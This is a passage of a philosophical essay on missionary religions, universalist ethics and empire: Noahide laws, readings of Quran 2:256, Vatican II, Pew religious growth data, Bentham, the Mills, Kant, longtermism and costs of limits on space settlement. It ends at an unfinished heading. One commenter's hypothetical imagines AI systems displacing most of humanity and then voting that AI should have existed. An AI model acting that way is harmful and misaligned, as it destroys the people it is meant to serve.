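Rabbinic Judaism, the tradition based on the Talmud, has a law for all humanity but little interest in converting non-Jews. The Talmud lists seven laws that God gave to the descendants of Noah, meaning everyone. They forbid idolatry, blasphemy, murder, theft, certain sexual relations and eating flesh torn from a living animal, and they require courts of justice. Jews have many more obligations, but a non-Jew can be righteous without them, and in the view that became standard, the righteous of all nations have a share in the world to come. The rabbis thus considered their teaching true for everyone but denied that outsiders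 had to join to benefit from it. They could even discourage applicants. According to the Talmud, they should ask a would-be convert why he wants to join a people in such distress, and accept him if he persists.

Müller overstated the case when he said that ancient Jews never thought of spreading their religion. The historian Josephus reports that the Jewish ruler John Hyrcanus, in the second century BCE, let the conquered Idumaeans stay in their country only if they adopted Jewish law. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus accuses the Pharisees of crossing sea and land to make one convert. The rabbinic position therefore took shape within a varied history and doesn't describe everything Jews have done.

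The Noahide laws also show that a universal law can support expansion that does not seek converts. The twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides ruled that nobody should force a non-Jew to become a Jew, but he also held that God had commanded Moses to compel all human beings to accept the seven laws. Jews of his time had no state that could attempt this, but a power that did could extend its rule over the whole world without gaining or wanting any new members. In the twentieth century, the Hasidic leader Menachem Mendel Schneerson encouraged his followers to teach non-Jews the seven laws by persuasion, a kind of mission that still did not seek converts.

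### Converts compared with star systems

Possible converts would run out far sooner than stars. Political economists calculated that each convert cost £200 and that missionaries would need more than 200,000 years to evangelise the world. Müller replied that they were adding grain to grain when they should have counted each grain as a living seed. If twelve apostles and their converts doubled their number every fifty years, they would reach eight billion people after about 29 doublings, or a little under 1,500 years. Only the newly born would then be left to convert. *Ad Gentes* treats the task as lasting until Christ's return and notes that the number of people who had hardly heard the gospel was increasing daily.

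A missionary religion can gain no more converts than there are people, but this limit does not make it easy to satisfy. If each soul counts equally, the last million converts matter as much as the first million. A total utilitarian who gives up one galaxy out of billions loses a tiny fraction of the value they could gain, but a church that agrees to leave half of humanity alone gives up half of what it hopes for. Two religions that each require exclusive membership cannot both convert nearly everyone. A religion that seeks only to be heard everywhere can coexist with others more easily, because the same person can listen to two preachers.

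Converts also differ from star systems in that they may count only if they come willingly. A star gives the same light whether settlers stole it or found it empty, but a person who recites a creed at swordpoint may have given the missionary nothing he wanted. This is partly why Nozick's missionary could accept a framework that bans force. *Ad Gentes* requires the Church to look into a convert's motives and, if necessary, purify them, so even a bribe or a wish to please could keep a conversion from counting.

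The history of one famous verse suggests that we need further argument to conclude that missionary religions have their own reason never to use force.

### The disputed meaning of "no compulsion in religion"

Verse 2:256 of the Quran says that there is no compulsion in religion, because truth stands out clearly from falsehood. Ibn Kathir took it to mean that Muslims should not force anyone to convert, since the proofs of Islam are so plain that force is unnecessary. Other scholars read the verse much more narrowly. The historian Patricia Crone, in openDemocracy's *No pressure, then*, identifies six main interpretations, all in place by the tenth century.

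| Interpretation | What the verse forbids |
|---|---|
| God repealed it when he later commanded war against unbelievers | Nothing any longer |
| It addressed parents in Medina whose children had grown up as Jews or Christians | Forcing those particular children to convert |
| It concerns *dhimmis*, non-Muslims living under Muslim protection | Forcing *dhimmis* to convert |
| God leaves people free to believe or not | Nothing, since it describes what God does |
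| Nobody can force another person's heart to believe | Nothing, since it describes what is possible |
| It protects Muslims from pressure to leave Islam | Forcing Muslims to renounce their faith |

The fifth interpretation came from the Mu'tazilites, a school of theologians who defended free will. They agreed that faith must come from within, but did not think this ruled out force. They argued that force reaches only outward behaviour, so a ruler who uses it leaves people's inner freedom intact. One Mu'tazilite even thought forced conversion a kindness, because the converts or their children would eventually believe sincerely and escape hell. *Maarif ul Quran*, a modern commentary, uses the same premise about faith to argue that the verse does not conflict with the Quran's verses about fighting.

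The claim that only free belief counts makes force inefficient but does not make it wrong, so it protects outsiders only if missionaries ignore long-term effects. If a forced convert has a 5% chance of becoming sincere and each of her many descendants has a much higher chance, someone who cares only about the eventual number of sincere believers may have a reason to force her.

Crone attributes the early restrictive interpretations to the society in which the interpreters lived. Islam had created its own state, and its members shared a public order founded on religion. Full freedom to choose a religion would have undermined that order and conflicted with the traditional rule that apostates should die. From the 1940s onward, one commentator after another reinterpreted the old statement that nobody can compel belief as a rule against trying to do so. Oasis, a research centre on relations between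 Christians and Muslims, likewise finds that many Muslims now take the words as absolute, while eminent exegetes of the past limited them to particular circumstances or thought them repealed.

Not everyone accepts the wider interpretation. Some Islamist writers praise the verse but apply it only to Jews and Christians, leaving atheists and Muslims who abandon Islam unprotected. Crone wrote that absolutely nobody still considered the verse repealed, but Al-Salafiyyah's *Tafsir Surah Al-Baqarah Ayat 256*, a page on a Salafi website, still lists repeal as one of two scholarly opinions. By contrast, Cato Institute's *No Compulsion in Religion* (2026) presents a case for liberty based on Islam's own principles. The verse gives Muslims who oppose coercion an authoritative text, but it has never been enough on its own to settle whom Muslims must leave in peace.

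### A church that limits its methods and keeps its aim

The Second Vatican Council issued *Dignitatis Humanae*, its declaration on religious freedom, on 7 December 1965, the same day as *Ad Gentes*. It repeats the command to make disciples of all nations and affirms that the one true religion subsists in the Catholic Church. It also declares that, within the limits of public order, no individual, group or government may force people to act against their beliefs in religious matters, in private or in public.

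One of the declaration's arguments is that faith is by nature a free act, which the Mu'tazilites could have accepted. The other fills the gap in their position. The bishops reasoned that human beings have a duty to seek the truth and can do so in a way that suits their nature only if nobody coerces them. The resulting right to freedom from coercion belongs to them as human beings, so it also protects people who neglect the search. It covers outward behaviour as well as inner belief, and the declaration expressly condemns governments that stop people from joining or leaving a religious community. A missionary who accepts this argument cannot cite the sincere faith of a woman's grandchildren to justify forcing her to convert.

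The bishops also limited persuasion, saying that missionaries should avoid anything with "a hint of coercion" and any dishonourable or unworthy kind of persuasion, especially with poor or uneducated people. *Ad Gentes* forbids enticing people into the faith with "worrisome wiles", in the English translation. A mission that offered food to hungry villagers only if they came for baptism would presumably break this rule, even though none of them would have felt threatened.

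Neither document limits how fast or how large the Church may grow. In the encyclical *Redemptoris Missio* (1990), Pope John Paul II wrote of an "urgent duty" to preach and said that contact with peoples who did not know Christ had convinced him even more of it. The bishops also thought that freedom would help the mission, because people can hear and accept an invitation more easily where nobody interferes. Besides protecting unbelievers from coercion by missionaries, a rule against coercion protects missionaries from hostile governments.

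The bishops based their argument for religious freedom on human nature, so it applies equally where Catholics are a large majority. They also insisted that a state which gives one religion special recognition must still guarantee freedom to all the others. Both points weigh against a sceptic's suspicion that the Church accepted religious freedom once it needed protection more than it could expect to dominate, although the bishops did have in mind governments that made life dangerous for believers.

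Their account of the past is less convincing. They conceded that Christians had at times acted against the spirit of the gospel, but maintained that the doctrine against forcing anyone into the faith had "always stood firm". Their notes cite the Fourth Council of Toledo (Spain, 633) in support. That council did forbid the forced baptism of Jews, but it also ordered Jews whom a king had already baptised by force to remain Christians. The doctrine could therefore hold for centuries while people were still forced to stay in the faith.

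### How religions have grown

In 1873 Müller expected the decisive struggle for the world to take place among the three missionary religions. He ranked Buddhism first in number of followers, thought the Parsis would last perhaps another century, and considered Brahmanism finished, although at least 110 million people still professed it. Today there are about 1.2 billion Hindus and still roughly 100,000 Zoroastrians.

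The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), which found that the number of Muslims grew fastest, while the number of Christians grew more slowly than the world's population. One chapter, *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020*, separates the effects of births and switching, which means having a different religion now than in childhood. The table gives its figures for switching among adults aged 18 to 54 and for births in 2010–15. The last column is a rough calculation of how many members a group of 100 would have one generation later at those rates, assuming that 2.1 children per woman keeps a population stable.

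| Group | Left, per 100 raised in it | Joined, per 100 raised in it | Children per woman | 100 members after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | about 1 | about 1 | 3.1 | 148 |
| Christians | 17.1 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 114 |
| No religion | 7.5 | 24.2 | 1.7 | 94 |
| Buddhists | 22.1 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 69 |

Without religious switching, 100 Christians would have become 129. The world's population, at about 2.5 children per woman, would have gone from 100 to 119, so switching alone makes Christianity's share of it fall instead of rise. The number of Muslims would grow by almost half in a generation, with hardly any net gain from conversion. Muslims were also the youngest group in 2010, with 35% under 15. Hindus, with birth rates near the world average and about as little switching as Muslims, kept a stable share of the population.

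The group with no religion gained the most from switching, a net 16.7 people for every 100 raised without one. Its share of the world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2% over the decade, according to Evangelical Focus' *A world with more Muslims and ‘nones’*. The rough calculation implies that the group will shrink only in the long run, because low birth rates can take decades to reduce a population. China's fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but its population began to decline only about thirty years later.

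These figures are limited as evidence about missions. Pew had surveys from 117 countries and territories, home to 92% of the world's people, and assumed that nobody switched religion in the rest. It could not isolate switching that happened during the decade. It also counted moves only between broad categories, so a Protestant mission that converted a million Catholics would not appear. Where leaving a religion is dangerous, some people who have left may not admit it to an interviewer. Even so, switching is uncommon enough that births should usually have the larger effect. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that 10% of adults under 55 who were raised in a religion have since left it for another or for none.

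Some small communities grow much faster than any group in the table without seeking outsiders. The Amish, a Christian people in North America, rarely seek converts, but the Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that they grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, or about 3.4% a year. They have large families, and most of their children choose baptism as young adults. The Amish insist that members join freely, but almost all of those who join were born among them.

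According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the number of Haredi Jews, the most strictly observant, grew from about 750,000 in Israel in 2009 to almost 1.4 million in 2024. Haredi women there have had more than six children on average. Some Haredi groups work hard to make other Jews more observant, but they do not try to convert non-Jews. At their present growth rate, the Amish would number eight billion in about three centuries. Nobody expects this, because land would run short, birth rates would fall and more young people would leave long before then. Amish doctrine contains no plan to expand, but it would not slow the growth either.

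A duty to convert outsiders is a poor guide to which religions are growing now. Of the three religions Müller classed as missionary, Islam is growing fast, mainly through births, Christianity is losing share, and Buddhism is shrinking. Hinduism, which he expected to decline, has held steady. Teachings about marriage, children and leaving the community may matter more, although Pew's comparison cannot separate their effects from those of living in a younger or poorer country.

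The duty to convert better explains how religions reached the places where they now grow through births. Buddhist monks carried their teaching from India to Ceylon and Central Asia, and Christian and Muslim preachers crossed continents, while most Hindus still live in India. Sub-Saharan Africa has become a centre of Christianity partly because missionaries worked there in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, though Pew counts the great-grandchildren of their converts as growth through births.

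## Universalist ethics and empire

Many nineteenth-century missionaries preached under the protection of European governments that had conquered the people the missionaries hoped to convert. Colonial officials often believed that they were bringing law or civilisation to people who lacked it. These officials wanted to rule, which is a different aim from gaining converts or acquiring star systems. Does believing that a morality is true for everyone commit a person to imposing it on those who don't accept it?

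Believing that a moral principle applies everywhere does not by itself commit someone to supporting conquest. Suppose a woman thinks slavery is wrong everywhere and learns that a distant kingdom practises it. She must think the kingdom's slaveholders are acting wrongly. But to conclude that her own country should conquer the kingdom, she would also have to believe that conquest would end slavery there without doing more harm than good, that her government is fit to carry it out, and that the kingdom's people have no right to be free of foreign rule that would forbid it. She could deny any of these without being any less of a universalist. Rejecting universalism doesn't rule out conquest either, since someone who thinks there are no universal moral truths could still invade the kingdom for its silver.

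Still, people who are sure they know how everyone should live may find the extra premises easier to believe.

### Walzer's two universalisms

The political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished two kinds of universalism in *Nation and Universe* (1989). Covering-law universalism holds that one law, one justice and one correct understanding of the good life apply to all humanity. Reiterative universalism holds that each people makes its own morality and way of life, and that every people's claim to do so deserves respect.

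Walzer found both kinds of universalism in the Hebrew Bible. Isaiah describes Israel as a light to the nations and expects many peoples to climb the same mountain eventually. In Amos, God reminds the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines out of Caphtor and the Syrians out of Kir. Israel's exodus was therefore one liberation among several, and nothing suggests that the other peoples ended up with the same laws. Walzer compares moral thinkers to a hundred architects, each designing a home or a temple. All of them could succeed with very different buildings, and they aren't looking for one perfect building that would make later designs unnecessary. The buildings would still share some features because they are all for human beings.

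In Walzer's account, covering laws encourage rule over others by making believers confident. Believers think they already live as everyone will live one day, so they see other peoples' histories as records of ignorance. The leaders of an expanding nation also have to justify themselves to the idealists among their followers, and Walzer doubts they can do so without appealing to a covering law.

He says only that covering-law universalism justifies domination, and expressly declines to say that it causes domination. His evidence supports no more than the claim about justification. Kipling's verses and Marx's articles on India show how people defended conquest, but conquerors might have found other defences if these had been unavailable. Showing that the doctrine makes conquest more likely would require comparing believers with equally powerful non-believers.

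A covering law could also forbid conquest. Walzer replies to this objection that the other laws in the same doctrine usually undermine the prohibition. Marxist-Leninists, for example, upheld every nation's right to self-determination while defending revolutionary wars against nations that resisted the course of history. This criticism is fair to Marxism-Leninism but doesn't apply to every universal morality. Nozick's rights bind everyone, yet they set no standard that a whole culture has to meet. Roberts reads Walzer as tying the thicker kind of universalism to a denial of pluralism, the existence of different communities with values of their own. If the danger comes from that denial, it depends on how much of life a law regulates, and a short list of universal prohibitions may be harmless.

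Reiterative universalism has dangers too. Walzer admits that people who accept that the Egyptians have their own liberation may leave them to achieve it without help. Nations that have just won their freedom often deny it to the next people who ask, even though they have no universal mission. Walzer's examples are Turkey's treatment of the Armenians and Nigeria's treatment of the Ibos. Sometimes these nations' nationalists have begun to rank their own culture above all others. Walzer says that other nationalists are afraid for their safety, or too absorbed in their own development to notice anyone else.

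Walzer also accepts that a multinational empire can be consistent with reiterative universalism, though not with democracy, as long as it lets each nation live in its own way. An empire that taxed its provinces but left their customs alone could meet this condition. His distinction explains forced assimilation better than it explains foreign rule.

### Utilitarians for and against empire

The early utilitarians shared a universal principle, that people should promote the greatest happiness, but they disagreed about empire. In 1793 Jeremy Bentham addressed the French National Convention in a pamphlet now known as *Emancipate Your Colonies!* He asked how revolutionaries who had just claimed the right to choose their own government could deny it to their colonists. Much of his case concerned costs. He argued that colonies brought wars, garrisons and well-paid posts for officials, while trade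 depended on how much capital French merchants had, which they could use elsewhere if the colonies left. Online Library of Liberty's *Jeremy Bentham relates a number of “abominations” to the French National Convention* quotes his attack on the government's monopoly of the sugar trade. He thought the monopoly was unjust to the colonists, but even more unjust among the French themselves.

Bentham made an exception for India. In the same pamphlet, he doubted that the declaration of rights would translate into Sanskrit, or that members of different castes would meet as equals. He advised the French to look for the least bad masters for the people of their Indian settlements, if those people had to have masters, and he wasn't sure the French could find any better than the English East India Company. In a postscript of 1829, he wrote that as a citizen of Great Britain and Ireland he still wanted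 to give up colonies, but that as a citizen of an empire that included India he wanted the reverse.

His follower James Mill went much further. Mill published *The History of British India* in 1817 without having visited the country or learned any of its languages, and argued that distance made him a better judge. He ranked societies on a single scale of civilisation according to how far they pursued useful ends, and put India low on it. He agreed with Bentham that colonies usually cost the ruling country more than they brought in and mainly benefited the few who got the jobs. But he thought British rule was good for Indians, and in 1819 he went to work for the East India Company.

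The two men could apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose taking over a province would cost the conquering country 2 units of well-being. The inhabitants would gain 10 if the new government ruled well and lose 10 if it ruled badly. If p is the probability that it would rule well, a total utilitarian should favour the takeover only if

10p − 10(1 − p) − 2 > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.6. Someone who expects foreign officials to be ignorant and self-serving might put p at 0.2. Someone who thinks the inhabitants can't govern themselves and that British officials know what they need might put it at 0.9. The people most likely to make the estimate are those who will hold the posts, as Bentham was well aware.

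In *Utilitarianism and Empire*, a collection of essays, the political theorist Jennifer Pitts contends that James Mill and his son John Stuart Mill, not Bentham, turned utilitarianism into an imperialist theory. Another contributor, Rosen, shows that Bentham used the idea of slavery to describe many degrees of subjection, including that of colonies. Bentham's exception for India complicates Pitts's contrast, because he sometimes used premises that support empire, although he relied on them much less than the Mills did.

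### John Stuart Mill on despotism and force

John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. He excluded children from this rule, as well as whole societies he considered to be in their infancy. He wrote that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. In his view, the principle of liberty applies only once people can improve through free and equal discussion.

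Later in *On Liberty*, he discussed writers who wanted to suppress polygamy among the Mormons of Utah. He disliked polygamy intensely, but said he was not aware that any community had a right to force another to be civilised. He accepted that opponents could send missionaries to preach against it. He also warned readers not to mistake his doctrine for indifference to other people's lives, and called for much more unselfish effort to promote the good of others.

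Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, distinguish empire, a form of government, from imperialism, a process of aggressive expansion. On their reading, Mill thought a civilised state could rule a less civilised people as a despot to prepare them for democracy, but could not attack them for that purpose. He believed conquest might benefit the conquered, but that this only made it less bad. He thought conquest was easier to justify as a response to aggression by a barbarian power.

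This makes Mill consistent, but it would not have restrained an empire much. Beaumont and Li say that he allowed peaceful dealings with distant peoples even though these made wars of conquest more likely. A trading company could therefore set up a post, wait for an attack and annex the attacker. They also suggest that Mill could regard some of India's Muslim and Maratha rulers as foreign occupiers, so that a war against them would count as protecting their subjects. After the war, the victors could justify staying on as paternal rulers.

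In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, also from 1859, Mill limited his rule against interfering in other countries' affairs to an "equal community of nations", such as Christian Europe. He excluded barbarians because he thought they could not be relied on to keep rules in return. In his view, their only right as a nation was to whatever treatment would soonest make them fit to become one.

Scholars disagree about what Mill wanted to do with this power. Some critics believe he favoured forced assimilation. Tunick, in *Tolerant Imperialism*, draws on Mill's writings and his work for the Company to argue that he wanted to protect Indians' legal rights, secure toleration for conflicting views, and develop a commercial society that could cope with natural threats. On this account, Mill thought the principle of liberty still applied in India. Campbell (2010), in *Mill's Liberal Project and Defence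 of Colonialism from a Post-Colonial Perspective*, traces Mill's support for colonial rule largely to that principle.

These readings are compatible. A ruler who thinks people everywhere should be free to develop may therefore impose courts and markets on them but leave their religion alone. Toleration would then limit how he governs but give him no reason to leave. Walzer judges Mill's motives kindly, but holds that a ruler who intends to give people self-government one day still denies it to them now.

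### The premises that supported empire

In *A Turn to Empire* (2005), Pitts points out that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Bentham all criticised European conquest in the late eighteenth century, while many leading liberals of the next two generations, including the Mills and, in France, Alexis de Tocqueville, defended it. Because thinkers with broadly universalist principles stood on both sides, she attributes the shift instead to a cruder theory of progress, which divided the world into civilised and barbarous peoples, and to Europeans' growing confidence in their own superiority.

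In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), Uday Singh Mehta argued that the dismissal of other peoples grew out of liberal universalism itself. In his account, liberals claim that all human beings have the same basic capacities, but expect people to show them in particular ways before counting them as fully rational. Liberals who met an unfamiliar way of life could therefore mistake it for an immature one and assume that they already knew how it ought to develop.

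The history of utilitarianism favours Pitts's view that one can hold a universalist ethics without supporting empire. The principle of utility does not rank peoples, and Bentham used it to argue against most European colonies. But he did not extend this argument to India, which supports Mehta's suspicion that universalists readily make exceptions for people they find hard to understand.

The Mills' argument depended on at least four further premises: that whole peoples can be placed on a single scale of progress, that those low on the scale cannot advance by discussion or imitation, that the foreigners who govern them know what is good for them and want to provide it, and that a people earns the right to self-government only by reaching a certain level. The first three are at least partly factual.

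John Stuart Mill himself doubted that a foreign government would meet the third condition. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that one people cannot really govern another but can keep it as a game preserve for its own use. He wanted a body of permanent experts to run India because he expected British ministers and voters to be ignorant about it and open to pressure from British settlers. Even a neighboring country could suffer under a foreign government. Walzer cites British officials' treatment of Irish peasants in the famine of 1845–49 as an obvious failure of equal concern.

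Walzer thinks that the Indian rebellion of 1857 refuted the belief that Indians were passive and waiting for rescue. It did show that many of them could organise and act. Mill could reply that people may be able to fight without being ready for representative government. But resistance also changes the utilitarian calculation, because rulers who meet it tend to become more brutal, and the benefits of their rule then have to outweigh the harm they do to keep it.

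The justification for settlement colonies depended on a different factual premise, that the land was unoccupied. Nineteenth-century writers commonly described the lands that Europeans settled in Australia and North America this way because they didn't count the societies already there as sovereign. A utilitarian who believed this could support mass emigration without thinking it took anything from anyone. The premise was usually false on Earth, and people who hope to fill unclaimed star systems need a similar one.

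### Kant's universal law against conquest

Immanuel Kant held that the same moral law binds every rational being, and he used it to condemn European conquest. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that strangers have a right to visit any country and offer to trade or associate with its people. The inhabitants must not treat a visitor as an enemy merely for arriving, but they may turn him away if doing so wouldn't cause his death, and he has no right to stay. Kant complained that for Europeans, visiting had come to mean conquering. They had treated America and parts of Africa as lands without owners because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. He thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict Europeans' entry.

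In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant allows newcomers to settle land that looks empty if they stay far enough from an existing people not to encroach on its use of the land. But if the inhabitants are herders or hunters who need large areas, newcomers may settle only by a contract that doesn't take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance. He considered the defence that colonisation benefits the world by civilising people, and rejected it because it would allow any means to a good end.

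For Kant, a government taking over a province would need the inhabitants' agreement even if it were certain to rule well. A utilitarian can oppose conquest just as firmly in practice if she believes that conquerors nearly always misjudge how likely they are to rule well, but she would have to reconsider if the evidence changed.

Kant is also the hardest case for Walzer's reply that other laws undermine a prohibition on conquest. He held that people who live side by side without a common legal authority have a duty to set one up, and may compel one another to join. A coloniser could have claimed to be enforcing this duty, but Kant considered that argument himself and denied that it justified founding colonies by force.

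Kant's views on race complicate any appeal to him as a critic of conquest. In the 1770s and 1780s he ranked races by their supposed abilities, and scholars dispute whether he had given up this ranking by the 1790s. If he still held it, his case against conquest shows that someone can believe in a racial hierarchy and deny that it gives anyone a right to rule. If he had abandoned it, his opposition to conquest fits Pitts's view that writers' attitudes to empire depended heavily on whether they believed in such a hierarchy.

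### Why utilitarians need not want believers

Unlike a missionary who hopes to convert everyone, a utilitarian cares whether others accept utilitarianism only because of the effects on well-being. If people would be happier following custom, religion or simple rules about honesty, utilitarians have a reason to leave those beliefs alone.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked when a utilitarian may break a generally useful rule. Some exceptions might do good only if few people knew about them. For example, a lie might relieve one person's suffering, while public approval of such lies would destroy trust. Secrecy could then make an act right that would otherwise be wrong. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret.

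He even allowed that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to keep away from the theory altogether, because its calculations are complicated and imprecise and might lead to bad results if people did them poorly. He thought none of this would be necessary in an ideal community of enlightened utilitarians.

The settlers might therefore prefer a galaxy of unbelievers if believers would make worse choices. The settlers have less reason than a church to preach, found schools or punish heresy.

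Utilitarians may have more reason than missionaries to govern without explaining themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected that the theory could divide people into a small group who understand why the rules exist and a large group who merely follow them. Missionaries have to tell outsiders what they believe, which gives the outsiders a chance to argue or refuse that they don't have when an official hides his real reasons.

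Sidgwick's position doesn't imply that a secretive elite should rule. Secrets come out, and people who can't question their rulers can't correct them, so a utilitarian could easily conclude that public rules and accountable government work better. This conclusion again depends partly on facts, and a group that thinks highly of its own judgement might not reach it.

### The charge that longtermism is colonial

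Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a major moral priority. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held the view and is now among its best-known critics, argued in several 2021 essays that it implies that humanity should subdue nature, maximise economic production and colonise the universe in order to create vast numbers of digital people. Torres fears that anyone who believes so much value is at stake could excuse terrible harm to people alive today. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later placed longtermism in a family of ideologies that they trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

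Torres has repeatedly cited a passage in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative and so have more influence on the future. To critics, this appears to justify the old ranking of peoples on new grounds.

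Another complaint concerns who decides what counts as a catastrophe for all humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group should not define this by its own vision of a technological utopia. People in formerly colonised countries might have good reason to object to such a group deciding for them, even if the rest of the universe is uninhabited.

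Defenders of longtermism most often reply that colonialism was evil because of what colonisers did to the inhabitants. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives around other stars, and some writers now say "settle" instead of "colonise" to avoid the comparison. If the stars are empty, settlers would dispossess nobody, but the complaint about who decides would still stand, and not everyone would necessarily benefit. People on Earth could end up poor and powerless compared with those who had taken everything else.

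Longtermists can also argue that their view does not require ruthless means. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns against violating people's rights to bring about better consequences. He also wants to prevent any single set of values from becoming permanent, and hopes that different societies can keep exploring moral questions. Bostrom's maxim puts safety ahead of speed, which removes one excuse for haste. But these principles restrain only the longtermists who accept them, and someone could accept Bostrom's calculations without accepting MacAskill's limits.

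Beckstead's suggestion likewise depends on his factual beliefs. In his thesis, he says that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important if the benefits are similar. He departed from this because of the supposed long-run effects of saving people in rich countries, but nobody has measured such effects over thousands of years. A longtermist who expected poor countries to contribute more to the future could reach the opposite conclusion. As with James Mill, the theory counts everyone equally, but a premise about productivity or progress implies that some people's lives are more useful than others'.

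The charge is therefore strongest against longtermists who trust their own estimates enough to act on everyone's behalf. It is much weaker against longtermism itself, because a person could accept that view and still think that nobody should settle space without wide agreement.

### When the heirs of a conquest judge it

As the United States approached its 250th anniversary, Oliver Habryka, who works on AI risk and runs the online forum LessWrong, proposed the maxim "Do not conquer what you cannot defend". He had in mind people who gather power for a good cause and then lose control of it. For instance, Marcus Aurelius left the Roman Empire to his disastrous son Commodus, whereas George Washington gave up power to strengthen a system that could outlast him. Habryka feared that his own movement had gathered more influence than it could protect, partly because many of its most capable members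 worked for the leading AI companies and were exposed to their incentives.

The next day he added a counterpart, "Let goodness conquer all that it can defend". He chose the colonisation of North America as the hardest test he could find. He said he was very glad it had happened, and that American democracy had been worth it despite the Trail of Tears, in which the United States drove Native nations from their lands, smallpox, and many other horrors. He did not claim that the atrocities were just. He also found it plausible that it would have been better to stop the early settlers and let trade and migration gradually mix the two ways of life. But if the only alternative had been to abandon the American project, he would have let it happen.

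Several commenters objected that the victors were judging the conquest by their own values. The people with the most reason to say it wasn't worth it had died, often along with their families. One commenter imagined a superior power that replaced every American with an unfeeling copy that loved the new flag. The copies would also praise the conquest, but that wouldn't show that it was worth it. Another imagined that AI systems had displaced most of humanity and then held a poll on whether AI should ever have existed, in which trillions of them would vote yes.

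Habryka replied that people can compare societies by standards that aren't specific to one society, for example by asking which society people would choose to move to. Their choices are reasonable evidence about where life is better. They don't settle whether founding the better society was right, since a country could be happy today because somebody murdered all its unhappy people.

Total utilitarians can accept only part of the commenters' objection. They would give no weight to copies that feel nothing, but they would count the happiness of real descendants, even those who exist only because of a conquest. To judge the conquest, they would have to compare it with the alternatives. One commenter thought that franker dealings with Native peoples might have produced a country more like New Zealand, and others doubted that modern democracy depended on taking the whole continent. If these commenters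 are right, the conquest could be wrong even by total utilitarian standards.

Another commenter denied that the atrocities had brought any benefit, arguing that slavery and the Trail of Tears had delayed and weakened American freedom. The commenter compared them to the childhood abuse of a brilliant doctor, who overcame it and whose talent did not depend on it. Habryka agreed that many of the evils had been simply evil, but denied that this was a reason to stop the whole enterprise.

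Asked what would have changed his mind, he said the balance would have been negative if the United States had kept slavery, or if it had invaded Europe or other stable civilisations. He was less certain about a case in which settler violence had reduced the Native population as much as disease actually did, but he leaned toward thinking it would not have been worth it. These answers set some limit on what the good may do, but a conqueror could easily decide that the society he wanted to invade wasn't a stable civilisation.

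Kant's rule would have required the colonists to make honest agreements with the people whose land they wanted. Under Habryka's maxims, it matters whether the conquerors are good and can keep what they take, but not whether the inhabitants consent.

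## How limits on expansion burden different views

Kant's demand for honest agreements protects people who already live somewhere, but only a limit on how fast or how far settlers expand would restrain them where nobody lives. How much such a limit burdens each group depends on the limit's terms and on how quickly the group's gains from expansion level off.

### What each rule costs

Suppose 1,000 star systems are within reach, and a group would take them all if no rule stopped it. The table shows how much of its maximum value the group keeps under each rule. The logarithmic view uses ln(1 + R), so that holding no systems has zero value. For the religion, the units are people instead of systems. Its members want everyone to join, and they value each convert equally.

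| Rule | Linear view | Logarithmic view | Bounded view, k = 10 | Religion that wants everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 5 a year | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 40% |
| Extent cap of 125 | 12.5% | 70% | over 99.99% | 12.5% |
| Non-encroachment, others hold nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-encroachment, others hold 900 | 10% | 67% | over 99.99% | 10% or 100% |

Under the cap, the linear view keeps 125/1,000 of its value, the logarithmic view keeps ln 126/ln 1,001, and the bounded view keeps 1 − e^(−12.5), about four parts in a million short of its maximum. A cap can still burden a bounded view, since one with k = 1,000 would keep only 19%. A lower cap can also do so. If the neighbours set it at ten systems, a bounded group with k = 10 would keep 63% of its maximum, so their own rule would burden them.

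A rate limit burdens a patient group very little. At five systems a year, a group needs 200 years to take all 1,000, so the average system comes into use about 100 years late. If people can use the systems for a million years, a linear group loses one part in 10,000 of the value.

The same rate limit is much harsher when several groups are expanding. If eight groups each take five systems a year, they take all 1,000 systems in 25 years and end up with 125 each, the same result as under an extent cap.

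Rate limits burden religions in another way, because people may die before missionaries reach them, whereas a star system is usually still there when settlers arrive late. In a stable population of 1,000 people who live for 80 years, an average of 12.5 people are born each year. A religion that may admit only five people a year, including its members' own children, can never reach more than 40% of them.

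How much an extent cap burdens a religion depends on what the cap counts. A cap on land would hardly affect a religion whose members are content to stay poor, but a cap of 125 members would force it to turn away people who wanted to join. A religion that only wants everyone to hear its teaching could go on preaching, but would have to refuse membership to the people it convinced. Settlers who stop at 125 star systems, by contrast, do not have to refuse anyone who wants to join.

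If other groups already hold 900 systems, a non-encroachment rule leaves the settlers at most 100, even if the others took theirs greedily. For the religion, the rule's effect depends on whether converting someone counts as taking her from her old community. If people belong only to themselves, persuading them encroaches on nobody, and the missionaries may still hope to convert all 1,000. If communities have a claim to their members, the missionaries may approach only the 100 people who have no religion.

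Greece's constitution forbids proselytism, and Greek courts convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, after he tried to interest a church cantor's wife in his beliefs. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his religious freedom. The court accepted that a state may act against improper methods, such as offering material advantages to gain converts, but found that the Greek courts had not shown that he used any.

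### A real proposal to cap development in space

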